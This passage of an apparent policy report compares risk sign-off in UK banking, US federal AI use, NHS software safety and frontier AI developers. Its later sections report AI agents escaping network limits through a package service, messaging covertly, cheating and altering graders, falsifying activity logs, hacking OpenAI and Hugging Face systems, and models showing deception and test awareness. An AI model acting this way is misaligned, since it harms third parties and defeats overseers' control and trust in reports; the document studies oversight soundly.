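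Abarca's fine bore little relation to the harm. The PRA started with 15% of his annual income of about £777,000, or £116,600, and reduced this by 30% to £81,620 because he settled early. The final fine was about a tenth of his annual income, or roughly four pence per affected customer. TSB paid about 400 times as much in redress. Gibson's fine reflected the danger and how far he fell short of his duty, but no fine could be proportionate to Kalati's death. Personal fines can deter careless executives and express blame, but someone else has to compensate the victims. An executive who stands to earn millions from a successful AI release might also accept losing a tenth of a year's pay.

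### Whether naming someone improves decisions

In a 2020 evaluation by the PRA, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the Senior Managers Regime had improved individuals' behaviour. But firms have reason to tell their regulator that its rules work, and the survey had no comparison group of banks without the regime. Penalties have also been too rare to show much, since their rarity could mean that managers behave well or that regulators find failings hard to prove. The best-known case before Abarca's was in 2018, when regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower.

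Researchers know more about personal responsibility for company accounts. After frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires chief executives and chief financial officers to personally certify each quarterly and annual report, including the controls behind it. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years.

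Shortly before the Act, the US financial markets regulator ordered executives of the largest companies to swear to the accuracy of their companies' accounts by August 2002. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found no significant market reaction. But Beverly Hirtle of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York studied the 42 bank holding companies covered by the order and found that share prices rose when executives certified, with larger rises at banks whose finances were harder for outsiders to assess. A signature may therefore provide some information where outsiders can see little else, as with an AI model, though share prices reflect what investors believe, not whether the accounts are accurate.

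Executives may also shift the problem to activities their signature does not cover. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) examined American companies from 1987 to 2005. After the Act, companies manipulated accounting estimates less but made more changes to the business itself to meet profit targets, for example by cutting research spending. The study cannot separate the effect of certification from the effects of the Act's other rules or the shock of the scandals. Still, an AI developer that needed a signature only for public releases might take more risks in internal deployment, where its own staff and systems use the model.

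Requiring executives to certify accounts has not stopped them from pleading ignorance either. Richard Scrushy, the chief executive of the health company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act with certifying false accounts. All five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud, but Scrushy said they had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. Ignorance is a weaker defence against a duty to take reasonable steps, because the prosecutor does not have to prove what the executive knew.

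Experiments reviewed in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) suggest that the effect of accountability depends on its form. People think more carefully if they learn before deciding that they will have to justify themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they do not know. If they know what the audience wants, they tend to agree with it, and if they have already decided, they tend to defend their choice. An executive who must explain a release to directors known to want it may therefore think no more carefully than one who does not have to explain it at all.

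In *Deescalation Strategies* (1992), Simonson and Staw asked students to act as managers who had backed a product that then sold badly. Students who expected to be assessed on how they made their decisions put less additional money into the product than those who expected to be assessed on results. This finding supports judging a signatory on the evidence they sought and the objections they considered.

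A longer experiment found partly the opposite. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty*, Chang and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability for a ten-month tournament. Those accountable for accuracy made better forecasts than those accountable for following good methods, and the gap grew over time. Those accountable for their methods shared knowledge more usefully, and combining the two kinds preserved some of the benefits of each. The forecasters could learn from results because their questions kept resolving. A person who signs off the risk of a rare catastrophe may never see a result, or may see one too late to learn from it, so a reviewer would have to rely mainly on the process. TSB's memorandum shows how that can go wrong, because the bank had an elaborate process and its directors still lacked the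 letter that mattered.

### The regime and AI

The government now wants the regime to cost less. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed reducing the number of roles that need approval in advance, and the regulators proposed giving banks more time to seek approval when a senior manager leaves unexpectedly. Fewer approvals would save time but give regulators fewer chances to reject an unsuitable person before anything goes wrong.

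In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee published *Artificial intelligence in financial services*. According to Regulation Tomorrow's summary, *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*, the committee thought that the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury were not doing enough about the risks. It asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on how much assurance senior managers need, and how far they are accountable, when AI causes harm.

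The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, gives examples of good and poor practice. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, said these do little to clarify what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that in November the regulator reminded firms that they and their senior managers remain responsible when they use AI agents, which can carry out tasks with little supervision. A manager at a bank that buys such an agent has to decide, much as Abarca did with SABIS, how far to trust a supplier's assurance about a system the bank did not build. The people at the AI developer who gave that assurance usually have no statement of responsibilities under the regime.

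## Officials and clinicians who already sign for AI systems

Government agencies and hospitals, like banks, must decide how far to trust AI that someone else built. In US federal agencies, a named official signs for the risk of each computer system, and since 2025 someone must also sign for each use of AI that could seriously affect people's rights or safety. In England's National Health Service (NHS), clinicians trained in digital safety assess software before hospital managers approve it. The benefit claimants and patients who would suffer most of the harm usually have no part in the decision.

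### The authorising official

The *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out the American procedure. A senior leader called the authorising official decides whether the security and privacy risk of running a system is acceptable. Staff may prepare the decision, but the official cannot delegate it. The official explicitly accepts risk to individuals, other organisations and the country, as well as to the agency.

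NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016), a short official summary, lists what the official receives: an executive summary, the security and privacy plan, the assessors' reports, and a plan for fixing known weaknesses. The signed decision states whether the system may operate, on what conditions and until when. For example, an official might let a benefits office use new software for one year, provided it fixes a flaw in the login page by March.

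An agency can drop the expiry date if it monitors the system well enough for the official to keep reviewing the risk. The official must then confirm at set intervals that the risk is still acceptable. A new operating system, a move to another building or a specific threat can also prompt a new decision. When a new authorising official takes over, they must review the existing permission and sign for it themselves if they accept the risk, much as a new duty holder does in British military aviation. Several officials can sign jointly, even from different organisations, and the permission lasts only while they all agree.

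This procedure deals with security and privacy. An AI tool could keep its data perfectly safe and still wrongly flag honest claimants as fraudsters.

### A second signature for high-impact AI

In April 2025, the White House budget office sent agencies a memo that covers some of these other risks. The Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects, for example, someone's civil rights, health or access to housing. The memo does not cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from the minimum practices.

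Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. The assessment covers the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, the likely effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and when the agency will reassess. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and the person who will accept the risk must see the reviewer's comments. The last item in the assessment is "risk acceptance, supported by a signature from the individual accepting the risk".

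The memo does not specify that individual's rank. Agencies must allow trained and accountable officials to accept AI risks "at the lowest appropriate level", preferably those who answer for the results of the work the AI supports. British military aviation does the opposite and sends larger risks to more senior officers. The budget office wanted to remove bottlenecks. A local manager may well understand the use better than an executive would, but may also be the person who most wants the tool.

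The independent reviewer has less power than a NASA technical authority, because the signatory has to receive the reviewer's comments but can sign without the reviewer's agreement. Even so, under a similar rule, TSB's board papers would have included the supplier's letter.

Each agency also has a Chief AI Officer, who can waive a minimum practice. The officer must explain in writing why following it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power, and must report each waiver to the budget office within 30 days and renew it every year. The agency must also publish a summary. Skipping an impact assessment can therefore require a more senior official than accepting the risks that the assessment describes.

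As with Starliner, much depends on who classifies the risk, because an agency can avoid the assessment more easily by deciding that a use is not high-impact. If the memo presumes that kind of use to be high-impact, an official has to justify the decision in writing, and the Chief AI Officer can overrule it. Small, short pilots are also exempt if the Chief AI Officer certifies them, though the agency should, where possible, follow the minimum practices and let people opt in or out.

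The White House promised in its *Fact Sheet* (2025) that accountability for AI would work like the existing process for government computer systems, without new layers of approval. But accepting the risk of an AI use is separate from authorising the system it runs on. One tool can therefore need two signatures, possibly from different people, and neither signature requires a judgement of the total risk.

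Agencies had until April 2026 to document the minimum practices, and must stop any high-impact use that does not comply. As of July 2026, the White House's list of budget office memos showed no replacement for M-25-21. According to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*, a later memo requires agencies to get model and system cards from AI suppliers, describing how they trained a model, how it scored on tests and how they reduced its risks. The signatory therefore has more documentation to review, most of it from the company selling the model.

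### The maker and the hospital

England's health service has one safety standard for companies that make software, DCB0129, and another for the hospitals and other care providers that use it, DCB0160. Each organisation must appoint a Clinical Safety Officer, an experienced clinician with current professional registration and knowledge of risk management. The officer oversees the search for hazards and the safety case. The hospital's top management then authorises the deployment, and so accepts the remaining risk on the hospital's behalf.

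The maker can reuse one safety case for all its customers, but each hospital needs its own, because the same software may be safe on one ward and dangerous on another. The NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* explains that the maker must also tell the hospital about any precautions it is leaving to the hospital. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* describes one national scheme in which a central group of safety staff checks the maker's documents and issues a "Clinical Authority to Release". This adds a check from outside both the maker and the hospital, but the hospital must still assess its own use of the product.

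NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health bodies need only "have regard to" the current 2018 versions of the standards. This means they must take the standards into account but can depart from them for a good reason. Parliament has since changed the law so that future versions can bind health bodies and their software suppliers. A public consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018).

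### An AI note-taker

Suppose a hospital wants a tool that listens to consultations and drafts the doctor's notes. A patient mentions that she has stopped taking warfarin, a blood thinner, but the draft lists it as a current medicine. If the doctor saves the note without noticing the error, a colleague may later choose the wrong treatment.

The maker's safety officer records this hazard, and its engineers test the tool on recorded consultations and make it highlight every medicine in the draft. Some errors remain, so the maker relies on the hospital to have a doctor check each note before saving it. The hospital's safety officer then has to find out whether doctors with ten minutes per patient will actually do so. The officer might try the tool with local accents and background noise, require training, and compare a sample of notes with the recordings.

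Suppose the trial shows that the tool gets a medicine wrong in 2% of notes and that doctors miss one in ten of these errors. A hospital that writes 50,000 notes a year would file about 100 that list a wrong medicine. Its managers must decide whether that is acceptable, which depends partly on how many mistakes doctors make when they type the notes themselves. They can make this comparison because the tool has one job and the hospital can count the tool's errors.

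If the maker later changes the language model, both error rates may change, and the safety case will describe a tool the hospital no longer uses. If doctors start asking the tool to suggest diagnoses, they create hazards that neither safety officer considered. NHS England admits that the current standards do not adequately address AI or "ambient voice technologies", the category that includes note-takers.

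In an American veterans' hospital, which a federal agency runs, the authorising official would sign for the security of the recordings. The agency would also have to decide whether the note-taker was high-impact. Under M-25-21 a use can be high-impact even when a human oversees it, so it might not be enough to argue that doctors base treatment on their own judgement rather than on the draft. If the agency decided that the note-taker was high-impact, someone would also have to sign for the risk to patients.

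### Most NHS tools have no safety case

In early 2025, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations, asking how many digital tools they used and which had safety cases (*Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, 2025). The 178 that gave a number reported 14,747 deployments, with each product counted once for every organisation that used it. Where organisations supplied data on safety cases, only 17% of deployments had both the maker's and the hospital's, about 13% had one of the two, and 70% had neither. Thirteen organisations had both for every tool, and 16 had no safety cases.

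A missing document does not prove that a tool is dangerous, and some hospitals may have assessed tools without keeping a record they could find. But the survey may also have missed many tools, since 21 hospital and community trusts said they used ten or fewer. Either way, faulty tools can put patients at risk. Oskrochi and colleagues cite an error in QRISK2, a calculator that estimates a patient's risk of heart attack or stroke, that forced clinicians to review seven years' worth of wrongly scored patients.

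The same researchers later looked for the causes. *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*, published by BMJ Group in August 2026, found that organisations had on average the equivalent of one full-time Clinical Safety Officer, while NHS trusts had 1.3. The average hospital or community trust reported 107 tools, so each full-time officer would have about 80 to look after. Officers probably had even less time than these figures suggest, because most also had other duties. At 11 organisations, the officer was a senior leader such as the chief nurse, who has the authority to stop a deployment but little time to study it.

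The researchers also found that many organisations understood the standards poorly and lacked working procedures for applying them. No central body routinely checks compliance, and the researchers want the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals, to do so. In NHS England's focus groups, makers, care providers and safety officers supported keeping the standards mandatory and thought the current means of enforcing them were too weak.

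The American evidence is thinner. FEDmanager's *New White House AI Guidance Focuses on American Products, Reviewing Risk* quotes Taka Ariga, a former AI chief at the federal personnel office, who doubted that agencies could deliver what the memo promised after losing AI staff to job cuts. His concern is plausible given the NHS's experience, but it is one person's opinion from 2025, not an audit. Outsiders can at least check whether waivers have become routine, because agencies must publish summaries of them.

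An AI developer could run into the same problem as the NHS even if it appoints a well-qualified signatory. If the developer releases a new version every few weeks, the signatory needs enough time and staff to examine each one, or the signature will mean very little.

### Where a general-purpose model does not fit

Both countries' procedures are for approving a particular use of software. A hospital can list what might go wrong with its note-taking tool because it knows who will use it and for what. Under M-25-21, an agency must reassess a system after a significant modification, including a significant change in its purpose or context. People find new purposes for a general-purpose model every day, so under such a rule its developer would have to reassess it continually.

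Hospitals and agencies can still assess their own uses of such a model, but an assessment of the note-taker will not cover whether the same model could help someone elsewhere make a weapon. That person will not write a safety case, and no hospital manager has the authority to accept the risk they pose. Only the developer, or a government with power over it, can decide about the model as a whole.

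The procedures are also designed for risks that one organisation can see and control. An authorising official reports significant decisions upwards so that the agency's leaders can see how its risks add up. Nobody can see how the risks add up across all the organisations that use a particular frontier model. Suppose 200 hospitals relied on one model, and each hospital's safety case considered only its own patients. If an update made the model leave out allergies, all 200 could start producing dangerous notes in the same week.

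Agencies and hospitals can stop using a system that turns out to be unsafe. If a hospital turns off its AI note-taker, clinicians can go back to typing their notes. A developer can also switch off a model that runs on its own servers, although customers who depend on it may suffer. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, other people can keep running their copies. Withdrawal also doesn't undo earlier harm. After the QRISK2 error, clinicians could use medical records to find the patients with wrong scores and reassess them. A developer that withdraws a frontier model usually has no comparable record of the people the model may have harmed.

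## Who approves releases inside frontier AI developers

Most large developers of frontier models publish a safety framework, a policy that explains which dangers they test for, which safeguards they apply, and how they decide whether to release a model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists accountability and conditions for halting development among the elements these policies share. Some laws now require a framework, but companies still largely choose who approves releases. At Anthropic and OpenAI, senior executives approve them, using evidence that comes mostly from company staff.

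### Anthropic's two signatories

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, centers on a risk report that the company publishes every three to six months. Anthropic's experts assess the risks and draft the report. Other employees look for gaps and weak methods, and trusted outsiders usually comment too. The draft and the comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment may go ahead.

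They then send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep the company to its public mission. At least 200 employees can read the full report, and the public gets a redacted version. The directors see the internal criticism, so they should know more than the NASA officials who read only Kilminster's fax, but they see it after the executives have decided.

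Anthropic's policy gives the decision to two officers and has no rule for resolving disagreements between them. One of them, the Responsible Scaling Officer, also proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, oversees its budget and receives reports of breaches. Unlike a NASA technical authority, this officer both runs the system and approves decisions under it. Anthropic has some protections against this conflict of interest. Employees can disclose a breach to an executive who doesn't report to the officer, or to a director if the complaint is about the officer. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

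Outsiders must review a risk report only if the Trust asks for a review, or if the report covers a model that could automate AI research and the public version leaves out information that a reader would need to judge the risk. The reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so the chief executive will usually have decided before they finish. Anthropic says it may later require them to finish before the board and the Trust consider the report.

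### When a rival's risk counts

Anthropic's policy used to work more like the American limit on launch risk. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version, from 2023, committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this commitment with a judgement about whether a model's benefits justify its risks. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, which might make the world less safe.

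This could well be true of any one company, but every company can make the same argument. If they all do, nobody pauses, even when all of them think the total risk is too high. Anthropic therefore requires both its board and the Trust to approve the risk report if it considers the risk from the whole industry to be high and a comparison with rivals plays "a major role" in its decision to go ahead. The weakness is that the executives who would otherwise decide alone also approve the reasoning, so they can influence how large a role the comparison seems to play.

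Ordinarily, neither the board nor the Trust has to approve a release. Anthropic designed the Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, to choose a majority of the directors. Since April 2026, Anthropic has also let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. The Trust could eventually replace directors who tolerated reckless releases, but by then the models would be in use.

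### OpenAI and the other developers

Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends which safeguards a model needs. The chief executive or a designee then makes the final decision, including whether to accept any residual risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework was still the foundation of its approach.

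| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who assembles the evidence | Its own experts | Its own staff, plus outside testers for the most capable models |
| Who advises | Other employees and usually some outsiders | The Safety Advisory Group |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate |
| Who else must agree | The board and the Trust, but only if rivals' risks play a major role | Nobody, though the board can reverse the decision |
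| What the public sees | A system card for a new model and regular risk reports | A system card for a new frontier model |

OpenAI's procedure is closer than most to the sign-off used by air forces and space agencies, because it makes an identifiable executive responsible for accepting residual risk. But the chief executive can reject the advisory group's recommendation, and the group's members are company leaders. At NASA such a disagreement would go one level up, but no OpenAI executive ranks above the chief executive, so only the board could settle it.

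The strength of the team that gathers OpenAI's evidence is also unclear. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. An advisory group can still meet after such a reorganisation, but its advice may get worse if fewer people have time to investigate.

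Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, a model that reaches a critical level of capability can go on general release only after a suitable corporate body, such as one of the company's safety councils, finds its safety case adequate. In September 2025 the company extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Meta's 2025 framework leaves approval to a leadership team, and Microsoft's similarly leaves it to executive officers.

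xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, said in its 2025 framework that it intended to designate risk owners, each responsible for reducing particular risks. But owning a risk is different from having the power to stop a release because of it. At TSB, Carlos Abarca owned the migration risk, while the board decided whether to go ahead.

### The pull towards release

Anthropic's policy bars outside reviewers from having a financial interest in the company, but sets no such condition for the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide on releases. Executives with no stake in their company's success would be hard to find. Owning shares gives them a reason to avoid a disaster, but a delayed release costs money immediately, while a catastrophe may never happen and would mostly hurt other people.

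Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, in what the Associated Press called the biggest offering ever. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that it had agreed to buy up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with such commitments needs new models to sell, and Anthropic's executives now also face the risk that announcing a delay will lower the share price.

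Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. This lets them justify delaying a release but doesn't force them to, because shareholders can sue over how the directors strike this balance and the public can't. The trustees, who hold no shares, have more freedom to object, but they don't decide on ordinary releases. Anthropic also said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

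OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, controlled by a non-profit foundation. In 2025 it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that its directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. The foundation's safety committee can also halt a release. These terms are stricter than Delaware's ordinary rule, though directors can still know what a delay would cost the company.

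OpenAI has refused at least one release at the risk of losing customers. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said this was because the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, was more prone to deception than earlier models, and was more likely to exceed its instructions to finish a task. OpenAI had planned to release it in October and scrapped it the day before its annual developer conference. Some users said they would switch to Anthropic.

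Jackson agrees with OpenAI's decision to withhold the model but thinks no private company should be making such decisions, because its competitors have a strong incentive to release first. Some people suspected that OpenAI withheld the model to advertise how powerful it was. Even if they were wrong, one refusal is weak evidence of how well the approval procedure works, since outsiders cannot see how many doubtful models OpenAI has approved.

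The refused model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was already on sale. On the day OpenAI confirmed its refusal, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The model often seemed to know it was in a simulation, so nobody can be sure it would do the same outside one. Much of the evidence about a model arrives after its release, so AI developers need a rule like the American military's, which requires someone to accept a risk again if it proves greater than expected.

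### The agents that reached Hugging Face

The most serious known failure at OpenAI in 2026 happened during internal training and cybersecurity tests and was unrelated to any release. Between May and July, AI agents acting without step-by-step human direction got around the restrictions on their network access. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues' summary of a United Nations scientific panel's findings, agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged messages, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into some of OpenAI's systems and some belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

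*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news report, adds that most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The agents used an internal service that supplied software packages to leave each other messages and reach the internet. The service became unstable and stopped on 4 July, and OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day.

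This was possible because people decided to let a capable model practise cyberattacks, chose how many agents to run and what they could use, and connected the package service to both the test environment and the internet. In May, engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic, but its wider significance became clear only in an audit in July. At one point OpenAI rebuilt the package service and deleted the agents' messages. When the tests restarted, the agents set up a new message board within days.

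Research and engineering staff presumably made most of these decisions as part of their ordinary work. OpenAI had the clearest opportunity for a formal sign-off when it restarted the tests. It had just had to rebuild the service, and it could have asked a senior person to confirm that the agents could not misuse the service again.

Requiring approval for public release could not have prevented the incident, because the harm to Hugging Face happened during testing and the main model was never going to be released publicly. Developers run such tests to find out whether a model is dangerous, then use the results as evidence when deciding whether to release it. In this case, the test itself was hazardous and needed its own approval.

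Anthropic had a similar problem on a smaller scale. After OpenAI's disclosure, it searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three incidents, and later a fourth. In each, a Claude model had reached the internet from another organisation's test environment and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic found these only by reviewing old records, so neither company's experience suggests that staff would reliably notice such a failure as it happened.

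### Why the frameworks missed it

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development for a model with a "Critical" capability, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. For the lower "High" rating, OpenAI promises not to deploy the model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. The safeguards during development therefore depend on someone recognising that an unfinished model is Critical, which may require dangerous tests.

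OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal obligations. It mainly covers models that OpenAI has released to outsiders, and includes internal use only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around human oversight. That exception fits what happened in the summer.

Anthropic's July policy goes further: the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving relevant decisions on development as well as deployment. The risk reports must cover any internal model that does large-scale research without human help. If Anthropic finds that an internal model poses a significantly greater risk of sabotage or runaway research than any it has reported on, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The company acknowledges that sabotage may first become a danger inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its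 successors or with the evidence about their safety.

But the 30-day deadline is for publication, and the model can already be in use by then. A later risk report also covers internal deployments since the previous report, including whether the decisions about them were reasonable. This may improve later decisions, but it cannot prevent harm from the deployments under review.

Release reviews are still useful. Tests before release led OpenAI to reject GPT-6.1 Astra, and some dangers become much greater once millions of people can use a model, including people who want to misuse it. A company's board also cannot meet before every experiment. If senior staff had to sign off thousands of small training runs, they would soon be as overworked as the NHS's safety officers and have little time for each run.

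The operating envelope used in British military aviation offers a way around this. A senior person could approve a set of limits for a whole class of experiments, such as which networks the models can reach, how many agents run together and which events stop the work. Researchers could work freely within those limits but would need new approval to exceed them. This approach would still have failed in July if the approver had wrongly believed that the package service was closed to the internet.

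### Pauses and reviews at OpenAI

OpenAI changed its procedures in stages. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* raised concerns about the Hugging Face incident and early signs that the company's upcoming Astra model might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold.

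On 20 September, an agent being trained to search for information got out again, this time by sending a question to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. The work stopped about two and a half hours after that. OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it found the cause and added two independent barriers.

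During this pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and reward. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called that "an aspirational north star" and said that each new level of capability makes AI harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. Under the proposal, developers would have to argue for safety while a signatory can still change the training. Its value will depend on who reads the documents and whether that person can refuse approval.

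OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes a more complete procedure with three stages:

- In research, staff train and test the model in isolated environments without live internet access.
- In internal deployment, employees use the model for real work, and it can reach the internet, company messages and source code.
- In external deployment, OpenAI offers the model to customers.

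At OpenAI, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to each new stage. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions, and the board committee oversees them. OpenAI describes the move to internal deployment as a major change in risk, because the model can then affect the systems the company uses to build and run its products. If OpenAI reviewed the model only before release, the model would already have had access to these systems.

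Developers still need controls during research, because a model may spend months in training before it is ready for its first review, sometimes alongside many others. OpenAI gives the example of 10,000 agents working together on a mathematical problem. It therefore monitors all its frontier research models and automatically stops the work if one reaches the internet. Someone has decided in advance to stop the work in that case, so nobody has to argue for it when it happens.

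A central control system can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and the output stops if the system itself fails. The 35 seconds do not include the time people take to decide to give the order. In September, people had been investigating for more than two hours before the work stopped. A faster switch will save very little time if employees are unsure whether they may interrupt an expensive training run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) points out that OpenAI does not claim its barriers are impossible to breach.

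Outsiders will have a somewhat larger role. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work on its premises to assess its models, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangement has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and what the assessors may publish. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers access like an employee's, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Assessors with limited access may still catch mistakes, but they can't tell the board much about systems they haven't seen.

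### A named owner and a tested stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to say publicly who can refuse a decision and who is accountable for approving it. A satisfactory answer would include a named person with defined authority, not just an office or committee, the date the arrangement began, a number that someone else can check, and a power to stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. A company that has never tested this power should say so.

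OpenAI's new procedure partly meets this standard, because the company has published a number and has stopped its own training more than once. But the standard requires a named owner, and neither a review by an unnamed group of staff nor Anthropic's description of two offices would satisfy that. Both companies could easily publish the name of the person who approved each move between stages and summarize whether anyone objected. Rosenbacke and colleagues would keep the objectors' names confidential so that junior employees could speak without being punished.

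They would also count how many decisions changed after an objection. This count is more informative than the number of stops, which might be high because the company is vigilant or because it keeps letting problems develop. If reviewers examined 50 decisions in a year and changed none, the developer might have made excellent decisions, but an outsider would have good reason to ask how thorough the reviews were.

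The same record would cover AI agents that keep running after the person who started them has moved to other work. Each agent would have a named owner, a written purpose, only the permissions that purpose requires, and a date on which it stops unless someone renews it. Because agents altered the program that graded them and falsified records of their own activity during the incident, Rosenbacke and colleagues want a separate system to record what each agent does.

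The more ambitious part of the proposal is a supervisor, a team inside each company with the same access as an employee. All the developers would pay into a common fund for these teams, so no company would directly pay the people who check it. The supervisor could stop the actions on a short, published list: starting a training run above a certain size, releasing a model above a certain level of capability, or letting agents work outside their closed environment. Concerns would go first to a senior person at the company, then to the board, and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The person with the power to stop these actions would not report to the chief executive.

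This would fill a gap in the companies' own procedures. In October, Rosenbacke and colleagues could not find any frontier developer that had described who outside the company could stop anything. The supervisor would also have authority before release. It might not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because nobody asked permission for those agents to leave their environment and the supervisor would have had no request to refuse. It could have ordered a halt in May, but only if it had understood the traffic better than OpenAI's own engineers did. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a named person can only stop activity they can see.

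For this reason they also want developers to publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Checking can take longer than training, but they warn against "review debt", in which a company starts on the next model before it has dealt with important questions about the last one. They suggest each developer commit in advance to which checks it must finish before the next step. At OpenAI, about two months passed between the first signs of trouble and an understanding of what those signs meant. At the current pace of development, a company could train a new model in that time.

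### Doing it halfway

A company could adopt something that resembles each part of the proposal but achieves little. It can record an objection after making the decision, which shows that it listened but not that the objection could have changed anything. It can call its outside evaluators supervisors without giving them any new power. It can let them stop a release only under conditions so narrow that they are never met, or add so many exceptions to the evaluators' access that they can't see the parts that matter. If the company chooses the evaluators and can end their contract, they aren't really independent. NPR's findings about OpenAI's pilot suggest that narrow access is already a problem in practice.

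Companies can also manipulate the published times by starting the clock late or by defining a complete review to exclude the hard questions. Even an honest supervisor may hesitate to use its powers. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and taken many smaller measures, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect every developer to welcome their questions and most to publish something. They fear investors will then assume someone has solved the problem.

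Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in making such records common. They also chose fifty older practices, from referees to bank supervisors, to illustrate their argument. These examples make the proposal more plausible, but they come from slower activities whose risks people could mostly describe in advance.

A developer could publish its decision-makers' names and its review times now without anyone else's agreement, and doing so would tell competitors little about its models. A power to stop is harder to adopt alone, because the first company to accept one might fall behind. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore put this power in a contract that takes effect only once enough developers have signed. Even then, a developer facing an expensive stop could withdraw or move the work to another country, so they think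 lasting oversight will need a law.

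## Who decides under AI laws and current proposals

A company does not need a government's permission to release a frontier model in Europe or the United States. The laws there let the developer judge whether the residual risk is acceptable, but increasingly require it to explain that judgement. In November 2026, California and a committee of the British Parliament proposed giving governments more power. The table compares three sets of rules that legislators have already passed.

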